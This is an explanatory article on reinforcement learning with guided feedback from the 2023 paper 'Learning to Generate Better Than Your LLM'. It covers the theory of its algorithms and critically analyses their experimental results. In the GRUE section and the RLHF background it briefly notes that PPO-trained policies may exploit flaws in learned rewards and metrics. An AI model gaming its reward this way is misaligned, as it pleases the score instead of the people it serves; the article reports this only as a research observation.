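# "Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM" and reinforcement learning with guided feedback

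## What problem did the paper set out to solve?

Reinforcement learning with guided feedback (RLGF) is a family of methods for training one language model with the help of another. Jonathan Chang and Kianté Brantley (joint first authors), Rajkumar Ramamurthy, Dipendra Misra and Wen Sun proposed it in 2023 in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (LLM means large language model). The model in training, the learner, writes text and receives a numerical reward for it. A second model, the guide, stays fixed and contributes only text, either writing an opening for the learner to finish or finishing something the learner began. Because the reward doesn't come from the guide, the learner can end up better than the guide. According to the Kempner Institute's page *Kianté Brantley*, Brantley is now an assistant professor of computer science at Harvard and an investigator at the institute, which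 is part of Harvard, and works on algorithms that learn from interactive feedback, as a way to reduce misalignment in systems built on large general-purpose models.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), based on the text so far. In reinforcement learning, this makes it a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. After pretraining alone, the model continues text the way a web page might, which is often not what a user wants. By 2023 the usual remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models.

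The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote model answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them token by token, on about 13,000 prompts.

Next comes a reward model. For each of some 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. A separate network reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. Training minimizes

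$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer that the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above its rival. The gap between two scores then works as an estimate of the log odds that a person would prefer the first answer.

In the last step, the SFT model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to score higher. For each token, PPO estimates an advantage, which is how much better that token was than the policy's average choice at that point. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. PPO also clips its updates, so changing a token's probability by more than a set fraction of its old value (20% in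 the experiments of Chang, Brantley and their co-authors) doesn't improve the training objective any further.

A policy that chases a learned score will find the score's weak spots, so RLHF charges it for drifting from where it started. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote the full reward as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

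where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the SFT model and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. This is the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one style of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind that the reward model saw in its own training. Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, tried leaving it out on a task where the model must continue a film review in a positive tone. PPO's sentiment score rose from 0.602 to 0.838, but perplexity, which measures how unnatural another language model finds the text, went from 33.8 to 41.9.

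The recipe worked well enough to become standard. Stiennon and colleagues used it to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

To see what Chang, Brantley and their co-authors wanted to change, it helps to look at a single answer as a chain of choices. The state is the prompt plus all tokens so far. The action is the next token. The transition from one state to the next involves no chance at all, since it only appends the token. The episode ends when the policy emits an end marker or reaches a length limit, and only then does a reward arrive. (The KL penalty applies at every token, but it carries no information about quality.)

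Ouyang and colleagues described the same training differently, as a "bandit" problem in which the model receives one prompt, gives one whole response and gets one reward. The difference often has little practical effect, but it matters a good deal for RLGF because the guide comes in partway through a text, and a bandit problem treats the whole response as a single choice. Anyone can start generation from any partial text by feeding that text to the model, whereas it is hard to start a robot or most other physical systems partway through a movement.

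### Two mismatches in supervised training

Why use reinforcement learning at all, when example answers are available? Chang, Brantley and their co-authors point to two mismatches in supervised training.

One mismatch is between the training loss and the task metric. The supervised loss penalizes the model for every reference token to which it gave a low probability, and Stiennon and colleagues had already noted that such a loss does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym. It also trains the model to imitate the bad examples in the data along with the good ones. A person judging a summary would treat the made-up fact as the worse error and would not reward imitation of bad examples.

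The other mismatch is between the text the model continues in training and the text it continues in use. During supervised training, every prefix comes from a human-written reference. In use, every prefix after the prompt is the model's own output, including its mistakes, and it has had no practice at recovering from them. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) had already proposed choosing at random, at each position during training, whether the model sees the true previous token or one it produced itself, with its own tokens becoming more likely as training goes on.

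This method only partly solves the problem. Huszár (2015) explains in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that the target at position $n$ is still the $n$th token of the reference, even if the model's prefix has diverged from it. If the reference begins "A dog jumps" and the model has written "A big", the training target for the third word is still "jumps".

Reinforcement learning deals with both mismatches. The reward can be the task metric itself, and the learner practises on prefixes that it wrote.

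### Why PPO has trouble finding good text

The drawback of PPO is that it has to search for good answers, which supervised training provides. Chang, Brantley and their co-authors argue that PPO is a general-purpose algorithm that explores the enormous space of texts inefficiently and makes no use of the properties specific to text.

A pretrained model gives a negligible probability to almost all possible texts, so counting them overstates the difficulty of finding a good one. In the film-review task, GPT-2 writes 48 tokens, choosing each from roughly 50,000, which allows about $10^{225}$ continuations. But good texts can still be rare among those the model is likely to write. Suppose, for illustration, that a good text depends on five choices and that the current policy gets each one right a fifth of the time. It then produces a good text once in $5^5 = 3{,}125$ attempts. If the reward is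 zero for everything else, PPO learns almost nothing from the other 3,124. If the policy instead starts from a partial text in which the first three choices are already right, it succeeds once in 25 attempts.

It is also hard to tell which tokens contributed to the reward, because a single score at the end covers all 48. If a good review contains one clumsy word, the high score rewards that word too. Only averaging over many texts separates the clumsy word's effect from that of the rest of the review. PPO trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial text, which helps, but that network learns from the same end-of-text scores.

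This problem is most serious when success is rare and the reward is all-or-nothing. A sentiment classifier, by contrast, gives partial credit to a partly positive review, so PPO has a signal to learn from at the start.

### The ancestor: learning to search

The 2023 paper's title echoes *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Kai-Wei Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015). (The two papers' first authors are different people named Chang. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the 2015 paper, supervised the doctorate of Brantley, a co-author of the 2023 paper.) The 2015 paper is about structured prediction, which covers tasks whose output has many interdependent parts, such as labelling the words of "John saw Mary" as noun, verb, noun.

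"Learning to search" methods make such predictions one decision at a time. A roll-in policy makes the decisions up to some intermediate point. The algorithm then tries each available action there, has a roll-out policy complete the output after each one, and compares the final losses. The learner should prefer the actions that lead to lower losses. Earlier algorithms of this type, including SEARN, DAgger and AggreVaTe, used a reference policy as the teacher and guaranteed that the learner would perform almost as well as that policy.

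That guarantee is useful when the teacher is excellent, but Kai-Wei Chang and colleagues asked what happens when the teacher is poor. Their example is a website that already has rules for laying out its landing page. A method that learns to do almost as well as those rules is useless, since the owner can keep the rules. Their answer depended on which policy rolls in and which policy rolls out.

| Roll-in by | Roll-out by | Result in the 2015 analysis |
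|---|---|---|
| Reference | Any policy | Can fail badly: the learner never practises recovering from its own mistakes |
| Learner | Reference | Can miss gains that a single changed decision would bring |
| Learner | Sometimes reference, sometimes learner | Good |
| Learner | Learner | Ordinary reinforcement learning, "which is much harder" |

Their algorithm, LOLS, follows the third row. It competes with both the reference policy and every policy that differs from the learner's own in one decision, so it can outperform a weak reference.

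PPO for language models is in the last row of the table. According to a footnote in the 2015 paper, its setting differs from reinforcement learning proper because a baseline policy exists before learning starts. RLHF has always had such a baseline in the SFT model, but used it only as a starting point and as the anchor for the KL penalty. RLGF also uses it during training, as a guide that generates text. Because the guide writes some of the openings, RLGF risks the problem shown in the first row of the table, so Chang, Brantley and their co-authors mix the guide's openings with the learner's own.

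### The immediate predecessor: the GRUE study

Ramamurthy and Brantley had already worked together on the 2022 study, which earned an oral presentation at the 2023 ICLR conference. That study supplied RL4LMs, an open-source library, and GRUE, a benchmark of seven tasks with reward functions. GRUE includes the film reviews and CommonGen, in which the model must write a sensible sentence from a handful of given words. The 2023 paper uses both tasks again.

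According to the study's abstract, reinforcement learning is generally better than supervised training at aligning models with human preferences. In its task-by-task summary, however, reinforcement learning alone beat supervised training on automatic metrics in only two of the seven tasks, film reviews and dialogue. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning beat supervised training alone on six. Human raters judged five of the tasks and favoured the combination on three, but their overall ranking put the supervised model level with or above the one that was also trained with PPO. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that PPO had exploited flaws in the metrics that only people noticed. These results suggest that PPO was useful after supervised training but a poor replacement for it.

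PPO improves text that is already roughly right much more readily than it discovers such text. The Allen Institute for AI's page *GRUE (General Reinforced-Language Understanding Evaluation)* gives an example from CommonGen, in which the model must write a sentence with "apron", "cut", "hat", "kitchen" and "sausage". The untrained model repeats the request. PPO alone produces "sausage in the kitchen on an apron." With supervised training first, PPO produces "A man is cutting sausage on an apron in a kitchen", which is a complete sentence, though it omits the hat.

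Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that vocabulary size was a core cause of instability, and they proposed NLPO, a variant of PPO that blocks unlikely tokens during training. RLGF instead changes where the learner starts generating during training or which model completes the text, and it keeps the full vocabulary.

### What "guided feedback" means

Because of its name, RLGF is easy to confuse with two other methods. In RLHF, people judge the model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model does this instead, either by choosing the better of two answers or by assigning the reward directly. The guide in RLGF supplies text rather than judgements, and a separate reward function scores the finished result, regardless of which parts the guide wrote. That function may be a sentiment classifier, a formula that compares a sentence with references, or a reward model fitted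 to human preferences, so human feedback can still enter through the reward.

The guide can therefore be a black box, such as a commercial model behind a paid interface, because the learner doesn't need access to its weights or probabilities. The guide also doesn't have to be good at evaluation, or even especially good at the task, as long as its partial texts can lead to useful results.

### Publication history

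The paper has two arXiv versions, dated 20 June and 13 November 2023. They differ in the guide, the tasks and the strength of the PPO baseline, so their results are not interchangeable. The NeurIPS 2023 listing uses the November abstract, and Brantley's publications page lists the venue as that conference's Workshop on Instruction Tuning and Instruction Following. Workshop papers usually get a lighter review than main conference papers. Brantley's page lists no later conference or journal version, and there appear to be no public reviews.

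## How can a learner improve on the model that guides it?

RLGF relies on a language model's built-in ability to start generating from any partial text. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that can start from states the designer chooses, and called the source of those states a restart distribution. Having one is a much weaker assumption than knowing exactly how the environment responds to every action, but a much stronger one than having only "irreversible" experience, in which an agent follows a single path and can't go back to try again from the middle.

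### Who writes the opening and who writes the ending

*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* adopts the roll-in and roll-out scheme of learning-to-search methods. In each training trial, the algorithm cuts off the roll-in text at some point. The roll-out policy then tries one token there, rather than every available token, and generates the rest of the text. Either the learner or the guide can do the roll-in, and either can do the roll-out. Each combination gives a different algorithm.

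| Algorithm | Roll-in by | Roll-out by | Advantages used in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Learner | Learner | Learner's |
| PPO++ | Guide with probability $\beta$, otherwise learner | Learner | Learner's |
| AggreVaTeD | Learner with probability $\beta$, otherwise guide | Guide | Guide's |

All three adjust the learner with the same clipped PPO update. The symbol $\beta$ is the guide's share of the roll-ins in PPO++ but the learner's share in AggreVaTeD. The paper's prose mistakenly gives $\beta$ as the probability that PPO++ performs the ordinary PPO update, but in the pseudocode that probability is $1-\beta$.

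### AggreVaTeD: judging a token by how the guide would finish

The idea behind AggreVaTeD comes from robotics. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) pointed out that many imitation methods treat every disagreement with an expert as equally bad. In its example, a learner that drives a car straight off a cliff can then imitate the expert very easily, because the expert just keeps going straight from then on. The paper's algorithm, AggreVaTe ("Aggregate Values to Imitate"), lets the learner drive until a random moment and try an action, then hands control to the expert and records the total penalty for the rest of the trip. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a gradient method for neural networks (the D stands for "differentiable"), and *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (Chang, Brantley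 and colleagues) replaced the gradient step with PPO's.

In each iteration on a language task, the learner, or sometimes the guide, writes an opening. The guide completes it, and the reward function scores the result. A value network learns to predict the reward the guide would get by completing any partial text. Comparing the actual scores with these predictions gives the guide's advantages, which PPO uses to update the learner.

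Suppose that at some point the guide picks token A 80% of the time and token B 20% of the time. When the guide finishes the text, openings with A earn 0.4 on average and openings with B earn 0.7. The guide's value at that point is

$$0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.46$$

so A has an advantage of $-0.06$ and B has an advantage of $+0.24$. A learner that always chooses B and then continues exactly as the guide does will earn 0.70. It has beaten the guide without writing a single continuation that the guide couldn't have written. The guide had the better token available all along and chose it too rarely.

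This works for almost any guide. A guide's advantages always average to zero when weighted by its own probabilities ($0.8 \times -0.06 + 0.2 \times 0.24 = 0$), so wherever some tokens are worse than average, others must be better. The learner can also do the same at later tokens, so 0.70 is a lower bound in this example.

The weakness of AggreVaTeD is that it values a token by how well the guide completes the text after it, on average. Suppose A has an ending worth 1.0, which the guide writes only 5% of the time. That ending is already included in A's average of 0.4, so AggreVaTeD still ranks B higher. For A to overtake B, the guide would have to write that ending more than half the time. Even if the learner could write it reliably after A, A's value would not change, because the guide writes the roll-outs.

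Kai-Wei Chang and colleagues proved that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large, even compared with a policy that differs from the learner's in one decision. They also ran experiments with a program that parses sentences, in which the learner produced the roll-ins. The parser attached 90.7% of words correctly when an optimal reference policy produced the roll-outs, but 75.8% when a bad one did. With the bad reference, accuracy rose to 89.4% when the learner produced about half of the roll-outs.

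### How far past the guide?

The guarantee for AggreVaTeD follows from an identity that appears as a lemma in Kakade and Langford. Write $V^{\pi}$ for the average reward of policy $\pi$, $g$ for the guide, $A^g$ for the guide's advantages and $H$ for the maximum text length in tokens. If $d^{\pi}$ is the distribution of partial texts $s$ that $\pi$ produces, then

$$V^{\pi} - V^{g} = H \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi}\big[A^{g}(s,a)\big]$$

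The learner's lead over the guide is the sum of the guide's advantages for the tokens the learner chose. In the example, the advantage is 0.24 at the first choice and zero afterwards.

AggreVaTeD tries to increase the right-hand side in each of $T$ iterations. Let $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ be the best average advantage that any one policy in the learner's model class could have achieved over the partial texts from all the iterations. Let $\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$ be how far the actual sequence of learners fell short of that. Averaging the identity over the iterations gives a mean lead of $H(\epsilon_{\text{class}} - \epsilon_{\text{regret}})$, and at least one of the learners must do as well as the mean. So for some iteration $t$,

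$$V^{\pi^t} \ge V^{g} + H(\epsilon_{\text{class}} - \epsilon_{\text{regret}})$$

Chang, Brantley and their co-authors state the result for a "no-regret" learner, for which $\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$ goes to zero as training continues, leaving only the margin $H\epsilon_{\text{class}}$. That margin can't be negative if the guide belongs to the learner's model class, since copying the guide would give an average advantage of zero. A GPT-2 guide for a GPT-2 learner meets this condition, but the GPT-3 guide also used in the paper's first version does not.

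A guide that is too good can mislead the learner. Ross and Bagnell describe a driver who can reach a goal by a short, narrow road between cliffs or by a longer, safe one. The expert drives the narrow road without trouble, so expert roll-outs make it look best. A learner without the expert's skill will then take that road and eventually fall. The equivalent in text would be an ambitious opening that a large guide can finish well but a small learner can't.

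The no-regret condition is harder to meet. Sun and colleagues say the earlier analysis doesn't hold for neural networks, because the loss is not convex in the network's parameters and gradient steps may get stuck. The guarantee for a language model therefore depends on PPO meeting the no-regret condition, which nobody has shown it will do. Even if it does, two smaller gaps remain. First, the guarantee is about some learner in the sequence, not necessarily the last, which is why Sun and colleagues reported the best policy so far. Second, the derivation takes its partial texts from the learner. Sun and colleagues let the expert's share of the roll-ins shrink to zero, whereas RLGF keeps it constant.

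Their experiments with neural networks are still encouraging. The learner beat its expert by 25% at balancing a pole on a cart and by 5.4% on a simulated walking robot, but reached only 97% of the expert's score on a hopping robot. These are small control problems, very different from generating text.

Sun and colleagues also proved that imitation can be exponentially faster than reinforcement learning, but this needs an optimal expert. Their example is a binary tree with rewards only at the leaves. A learner that is told exactly how well an optimal expert would do from each branch can rule out half the tree at once, so the total reward it loses while learning grows with the logarithm of the tree's size. A reinforcement learner doesn't have this information, and its loss grows at least with the square root of the tree's size. A mediocre guide can point to the wrong half, as it does with A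 and B.

### PPO++: starting where the guide left off

PPO++ reverses the roles. The guide writes some of the openings, the learner writes all the endings, and the value network predicts the learner's own reward. The guide can no longer make a good token look bad by finishing the text poorly, but it still affects which partial texts the learner practises on.

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 if the text contains two particular tokens in a row and 0 otherwise, and the learner picks each token 1% of the time. The learner succeeds once in 10,000 tries when it starts from the prompt, but once in 100 when it starts from a guide's text that already ends with the first token. PPO can learn from these successes to raise the probability of the second token after the first.

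Say that this probability reaches 50%. The first token now leads to success half the time, up from once in 100 times. The average over all choices at that point is still only 0.005, so the first token's advantage is 0.495, up from about 0.01. When the learner next happens to pick that token from the prompt and earns a reward, PPO can start to make it more common too. PPO++ therefore needs some trials that begin at or near the prompt, because practice on the ending makes the first token valuable but doesn't teach the learner to write it.

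Kakade and Langford give a more extreme example, in which an agent starts at one end of a row of states, the goal is at the other end, and two of the agent's three actions move it backwards. With 50 states, an agent that acts at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal. Until it does, its estimate of the gradient is zero, so it has no information about which direction to change in. Starting some trials near the goal removes this problem.

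The improvement from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 applies only to trials where the guide supplied the correct first token. If the guide also writes that token 1% of the time, trials that start from its texts succeed no more often overall than trials that start from the prompt. PPO++ explores better than PPO when the guide produces useful partial texts more often than the learner does.

### What the guide has to cover

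The formal guarantee for PPO++ compares the learner with the best possible policy $\pi^\star$ instead of with the guide. If half of the trials start from the guide's partial texts, then

$$V^{\pi^t} \ge V^{\pi^\star} - O\!\left(H^2 \, \max_s \frac{d^{\pi^\star}(s)}{d^{g}(s)} \; \epsilon\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the average gain the learner could still make by changing one token and then writing the rest itself. Intuitively, if the learner has almost nothing left to gain on the texts where it practises, it must be close to optimal, provided those texts include the ones an optimal policy would write.

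Chang, Brantley and their co-authors take this result from Kakade and Langford, whose version is for tasks without a fixed length. One factor of $H$ arises because small errors add up over the length of the text. The other covers the case where a given restart text makes up only about $1/H$ of what the learner sees after restarting. For the 48-token film reviews, $H^2$ is 2,304. If the fraction in the formula were 10 and the hidden constant 1, guaranteeing a result within 0.1 of the optimum would require an $\epsilon$ of about four millionths. The bound is therefore more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting performance.

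The fraction measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all partial texts, of how often the best policy would produce the text to how often the guide does. If the best policy used some opening half the time and the guide used it once in a thousand texts, the ratio would be at least 500. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) calls the general form of this quantity the distribution mismatch coefficient and uses it to describe how difficult exploration is. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that it is finite only if the restart distribution includes every state that the target policy visits.

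This condition is severe for language. If the best policy makes each of its tokens twice as likely as the guide does, the ratio after 48 tokens is $2^{48}$, or nearly 300 trillion. The ratio can also be infinite, because the guide in the second version uses nucleus sampling, which picks only from the most likely tokens at each step and so never produces some texts. Chang, Brantley and their co-authors consider it reasonable to expect good coverage from an SFT model, but they don't measure it, and finding the maximum over all partial texts would be nearly impossible.

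PPO++ may still work, because the bound describes the worst case. The same argument also applies to comparison policies other than the best one, so a guide that misses the best texts may still lead the learner towards the best texts that it does cover.

Chang, Brantley and their co-authors also claim, without proof, that mixing in the learner's own roll-ins makes sure that PPO++ "in practice never underperforms default PPO". The mixing does help the learner practise recovering from its own mistakes. But each trial that starts from a guide's text replaces one that PPO would have used differently, and both kinds of trial change the same network. Kakade and Langford concluded that, in general, not every update can improve results both from the restart texts and from the original starting point. They suggested mixing the two kinds of start to make joint improvement at least possible, but said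 they had not formalized this.

### D²LOLS: one method after the other

AggreVaTeD gives quick feedback, but it values each token by how well the guide would finish the text from there. PPO++ removes that limit, but it learns slowly while the learner's endings are poor. D²LOLS (Direct and Differentiable Locally Optimal Learning to Search) runs AggreVaTeD for a fraction $\alpha$ of the iterations and PPO++ for the rest. In the example with A and B, the first phase teaches the learner to prefer B. In the second phase the learner writes its own roll-outs, so once it can produce the ending worth 1.0, A's value rises and the learner can switch to A.

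LOLS, its 2015 ancestor, combined the two sources of feedback throughout training by choosing at random whether the reference or the learner would write each roll-out. In the 2023 reimplementation, every iteration collects both kinds of trial and updates the learner on a weighted sum:

$$\alpha A^{\pi}(s,a) + (1-\alpha) A^{g}(s,a)$$

Combining the two advantages becomes a problem when they disagree. Suppose the learner picks A and B equally often and earns 1.0 after A and 0.7 after B. Its own advantages are $+0.15$ for A and $-0.15$ for B, while the guide's are still $-0.06$ and $+0.24$. With equal weights, both tokens come out at $+0.045$, so the learner isn't pushed towards either one, even though it earns more after A. More data won't help, because the estimates are already exact.

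Chang, Brantley and their co-authors measure this by the difference between the sum of the two best advantages ($0.24 + 0.15 = 0.39$) and the best sum ($0.09$). LOLS works as intended only if this gap is small. Kai-Wei Chang and colleagues noticed the problem in 2015 and wanted to control the two goals separately, though their parser did well despite it. D²LOLS avoids the conflict by never using both kinds of advantage in the same update.

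"Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM" states that once D²LOLS converges, its policy is at least as good as the guide, and no change to a single decision would improve it by much. This assumes an update rule that guarantees steady improvement, such as the cautious policy mixing of Kakade and Langford or trust-region policy optimization, the predecessor of PPO. The experiments use PPO, which a footnote justifies by saying that it follows the same principle of small steps. Even the stricter rule guarantees steady improvement only in the average result over the restart texts. Results from the bare prompt could get worse, and the policy could lose the lead over the guide that it had gained through AggreVaTeD. Convergence may also be slow. Kai-Wei Chang and colleagues constructed a problem in which any method that changes one decision at a time needs a number of updates exponential in the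 length of the output.

### What the guide costs

Standard RLHF already keeps the SFT model in memory for the KL penalty, so Chang, Brantley and their co-authors argue that using it as the guide adds little overhead. In their summarization experiments, the learner was a small set of trainable adapters on top of a frozen SFT model, so the learner and guide could share nearly all their weights. After training, the learner runs without the guide.

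A guide still adds some computation because it has to generate text token by token, whereas the KL penalty only requires the SFT model to score a finished text in a single pass. AggreVaTeD needs the guide to write an ending in every trial. PPO++ needs it only for a share of the openings, so it costs considerably less if the guide is a commercial model that charges by the token.

In the summarization experiments, the same SFT model served as the guide and as the learner's starting point, so the guide's advantages are nearly the same as the learner's at first. AggreVaTeD keeps using the guide's advantages and so carries out roughly one round of improvement on the SFT model, while PPO re-estimates the learner's advantages as the learner improves.

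With PPO++, such a guide provides few new openings at the start, apart from the effect of nucleus sampling. It may become more useful later, when the learner has drifted away from texts it used to write. Kakade and Langford give a two-state example in which this drift does serious damage. As the agent learned to stay in one state, the share of its time spent in the other fell from 20% to as little as one part in ten million. Its progress stalled because it hardly ever visited the state where it still had something to learn. A fixed guide would keep bringing the learner back to such states.

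## Did guided training beat PPO in the experiments?

In the first version of *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, guided training beat PPO by a wide margin at writing positive film reviews, but PPO caught up on that task in the second version. The best remaining evidence for guided training is a summarization experiment that appears only in the second version. Chang, Brantley and their co-authors report just one training run per algorithm for that experiment.

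### Tasks, rewards and metrics

Both versions use the film-review and CommonGen tasks from GRUE. In the film-review task, called IMDB after its data source, GPT-2 continues a review from an opening of up to 64 tokens, and the sentiment classifier scores the result from 0 to 1. In CommonGen, T5-base (a small model from Google) receives three to five words and writes at most 20 tokens. The reward combines two measures of similarity to human-written sentences. CIDEr-D counts shared word sequences and gives rarer ones more weight, while SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that the sentences mention.

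The second version adds TL;DR, a task in which GPT-J, a larger open model, summarizes Reddit posts in up to 50 tokens. The reward comes from a model the team trained on human preferences between summaries. On test pairs, this reward model picked the human-preferred summary 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A separate judge, Meta's Llama2-13B-chat, compared each generated summary with a reference summary from the dataset, with the two presented in random order. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the generated summary won.

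| Task | Model | Reward | Other metrics | Seeds in the second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | GPT-2 | Sentiment classifier | Two kinds of perplexity | 3 |
| CommonGen | T5-base | CIDEr-D and SPICE combined | BLEU-4 (word overlap) | 3 |
| TL;DR | GPT-J | Learned reward model | Two kinds of perplexity, win rate, ROUGE (word overlap) | 1 |

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so three seeds means three separate runs. In the second version, "perplexity" measures how unlikely the reference texts are under the trained model, and "output perplexity" measures how unlikely the trained model's own texts are under a general model such as GPT-J. Lower is better for both.

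In each experiment, the guided algorithms use the same learning rate, batch size and other common settings as the PPO baseline. This makes the comparison reasonably fair, provided PPO can perform well with those settings.

### Film reviews: a lead that disappeared

The average sentiment scores on IMDB show how much depended on the baseline.

| Training | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
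| SFT only | 0.552 | 0.55 |
| SFT, then PPO | 0.767 | 0.97 |
| SFT, then PPO++ | 0.883 | 0.97 |
| SFT, then D²LOLS | 0.903 | 0.97 |

The gaps in the first version are too large to be noise. PPO++ led PPO by 0.116, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.018 for PPO and 0.011 for PPO++.

In an appendix to the first version, the team also changed the starting point for reinforcement learning. PPO reached 0.767 when it started from the SFT model and 0.863 when it started from a model trained with AggreVaTeD. For PPO++, the same change raised the score only from 0.883 to 0.896. (PPO++ after AggreVaTeD is D²LOLS, so the 0.896 should have matched the 0.903 in the main results.) Either starting from AggreVaTeD or using PPO++ alone therefore gave most of the benefit of combining them.

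By the second version, PPO had gained 0.20 without any guide. The SFT model it started from had hardly changed, and the two versions list the same learning rate, batch size, number of training steps and clipping range for IMDB. The objective was different:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

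Here $\pi_0$ is the SFT model, $\lambda$ is the KL coefficient and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of reference texts. The first version started $\lambda$ at 0.1 and adapted it during training, while the second fixes it at 0.001. The last term, with weight $\eta = 0.1$, is new. It continues supervised training alongside reinforcement learning by rewarding the model for giving the reference texts a high probability.

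Suppose the learner writes a 48-token review and gives every token a probability 10% higher than the SFT model does. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the penalty would be about 0.46, nearly half of the highest possible sentiment score. With a coefficient of 0.001, it would be less than 0.005. The old penalty probably limited PPO's score, and Ramamurthy and colleagues had already seen PPO's score on this task jump when they removed the penalty.

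This explanation is an inference, because no experiment changes one setting at a time between the two versions. Chang, Brantley and their co-authors found that all the algorithms were robust to changes in the KL coefficient in the second version, which suggests the explanation may be wrong. Weakening the new likelihood term, however, made perplexity rise sharply for both PPO and the guided algorithms. That term may have made the low KL coefficient safe to use by providing another way to keep the model close to natural text.

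PPO didn't need a guide in the second version, but a score of 0.97 also leaves little room for improvement, so the result can't show whether a guide would help on a harder version of the task. In the first version, guided training beat a PPO baseline that was far from its best.

The second version nevertheless states that D²LOLS outperforms PPO on every IMDB metric. D²LOLS has a perplexity of 43.88 against PPO's 44.92, but the standard deviations are 2.37 and 1.78. Its output perplexity is 2.92 against PPO's 3.17, but PPO's standard deviation is 0.62. PPO++ is also nominally better than PPO on perplexity, at 44.83. None of these differences is convincing with three runs. Low output perplexity is also an ambiguous sign of quality. The trained models write more predictable text than untrained GPT-2, which scores 5.64, but a model that repeats stock praise would also score low.

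LOLS was less reliable. Its sentiment score averaged 0.93, and its perplexity averaged 53.30 with a standard deviation of 16.70, about seven times that of D²LOLS. This fits the theoretical concern about mixing the guide's and the learner's advantages in one update, although three runs can't establish the cause.

### Did GPT-2 really outperform GPT-3?

The paper's title refers to beating the guide, not PPO. In the paper's second version, the guide is always the SFT model with nucleus sampling. AggreVaTeD raised the sentiment score from the SFT model's 0.55 to 0.95, so a learner can improve on a guide by learning from the guide's completions. But PPO, which had no guide, also beat the SFT model on the reward in all three tasks.

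The paper's first version includes a more ambitious test, in which GPT-3 guides GPT-2. GPT-3 scored 0.77 on its own. The abstract presents GPT-2 outperforming GPT-3 as a notable result, and GPT-2 did so with two of the three guided algorithms.

| Algorithm | SFT model as guide (scores 0.552) | GPT-3 as guide (scores 0.77) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO++ | 0.883 | 0.867 |
| D²LOLS | 0.903 | 0.879 |

AggreVaTeD is the exception. With GPT-3 as its guide, it scored 0.761, slightly below GPT-3. Yet *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* states in its theoretical part that a GPT-2 model trained this way learned to outperform GPT-3. The guarantee for AggreVaTeD doesn't rule out such a result when the guide is GPT-3.

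GPT-3 was also easy to beat because it was only prompted for the task, whereas GPT-2 was trained on the same sentiment score used to compare them. Ordinary PPO, without a guide, brought GPT-2 to 0.767 in the same version, practically level with GPT-3. The result is evidence that a small model can overtake a large one on a narrow task by training for it, but it is very weak evidence about general writing ability.

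More surprisingly, the stronger guide, GPT-3, didn't produce stronger learners. Learners guided by the weak SFT model did slightly better with both algorithms in the table. The differences are only 0.016 and 0.024, and the GPT-3 results come from one seed, so they don't show that the SFT model is the better guide. Still, GPT-3's own sentiment score was more than 0.2 higher than the SFT model's, and the learners it guided had no such advantage.

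One plausible reason is that PPO++ never uses the guide's endings, so GPT-3's skill at finishing a review would not have helped. GPT-3 might also write openings that GPT-2 would rarely produce. The experiment doesn't test either explanation. The paper's second version removes GPT-3 altogether, along with the claim in the abstract.

### CommonGen: gaps smaller than the noise

On CommonGen, the second version has these results, with standard deviations over three runs:

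| Training | CIDEr-D | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 14.32 ± 0.15 | 31.73 ± 0.34 |
| SFT, then PPO | 16.91 ± 0.29 | 32.61 ± 0.06 |
| SFT, then PPO++ | 16.94 ± 0.53 | 32.75 ± 0.21 |
| SFT, then AggreVaTeD | 16.90 ± 0.09 | 32.44 ± 0.02 |
| SFT, then LOLS | 16.91 ± 0.22 | 32.80 ± 0.20 |
| SFT, then D²LOLS | 16.96 ± 0.18 | 32.83 ± 0.09 |

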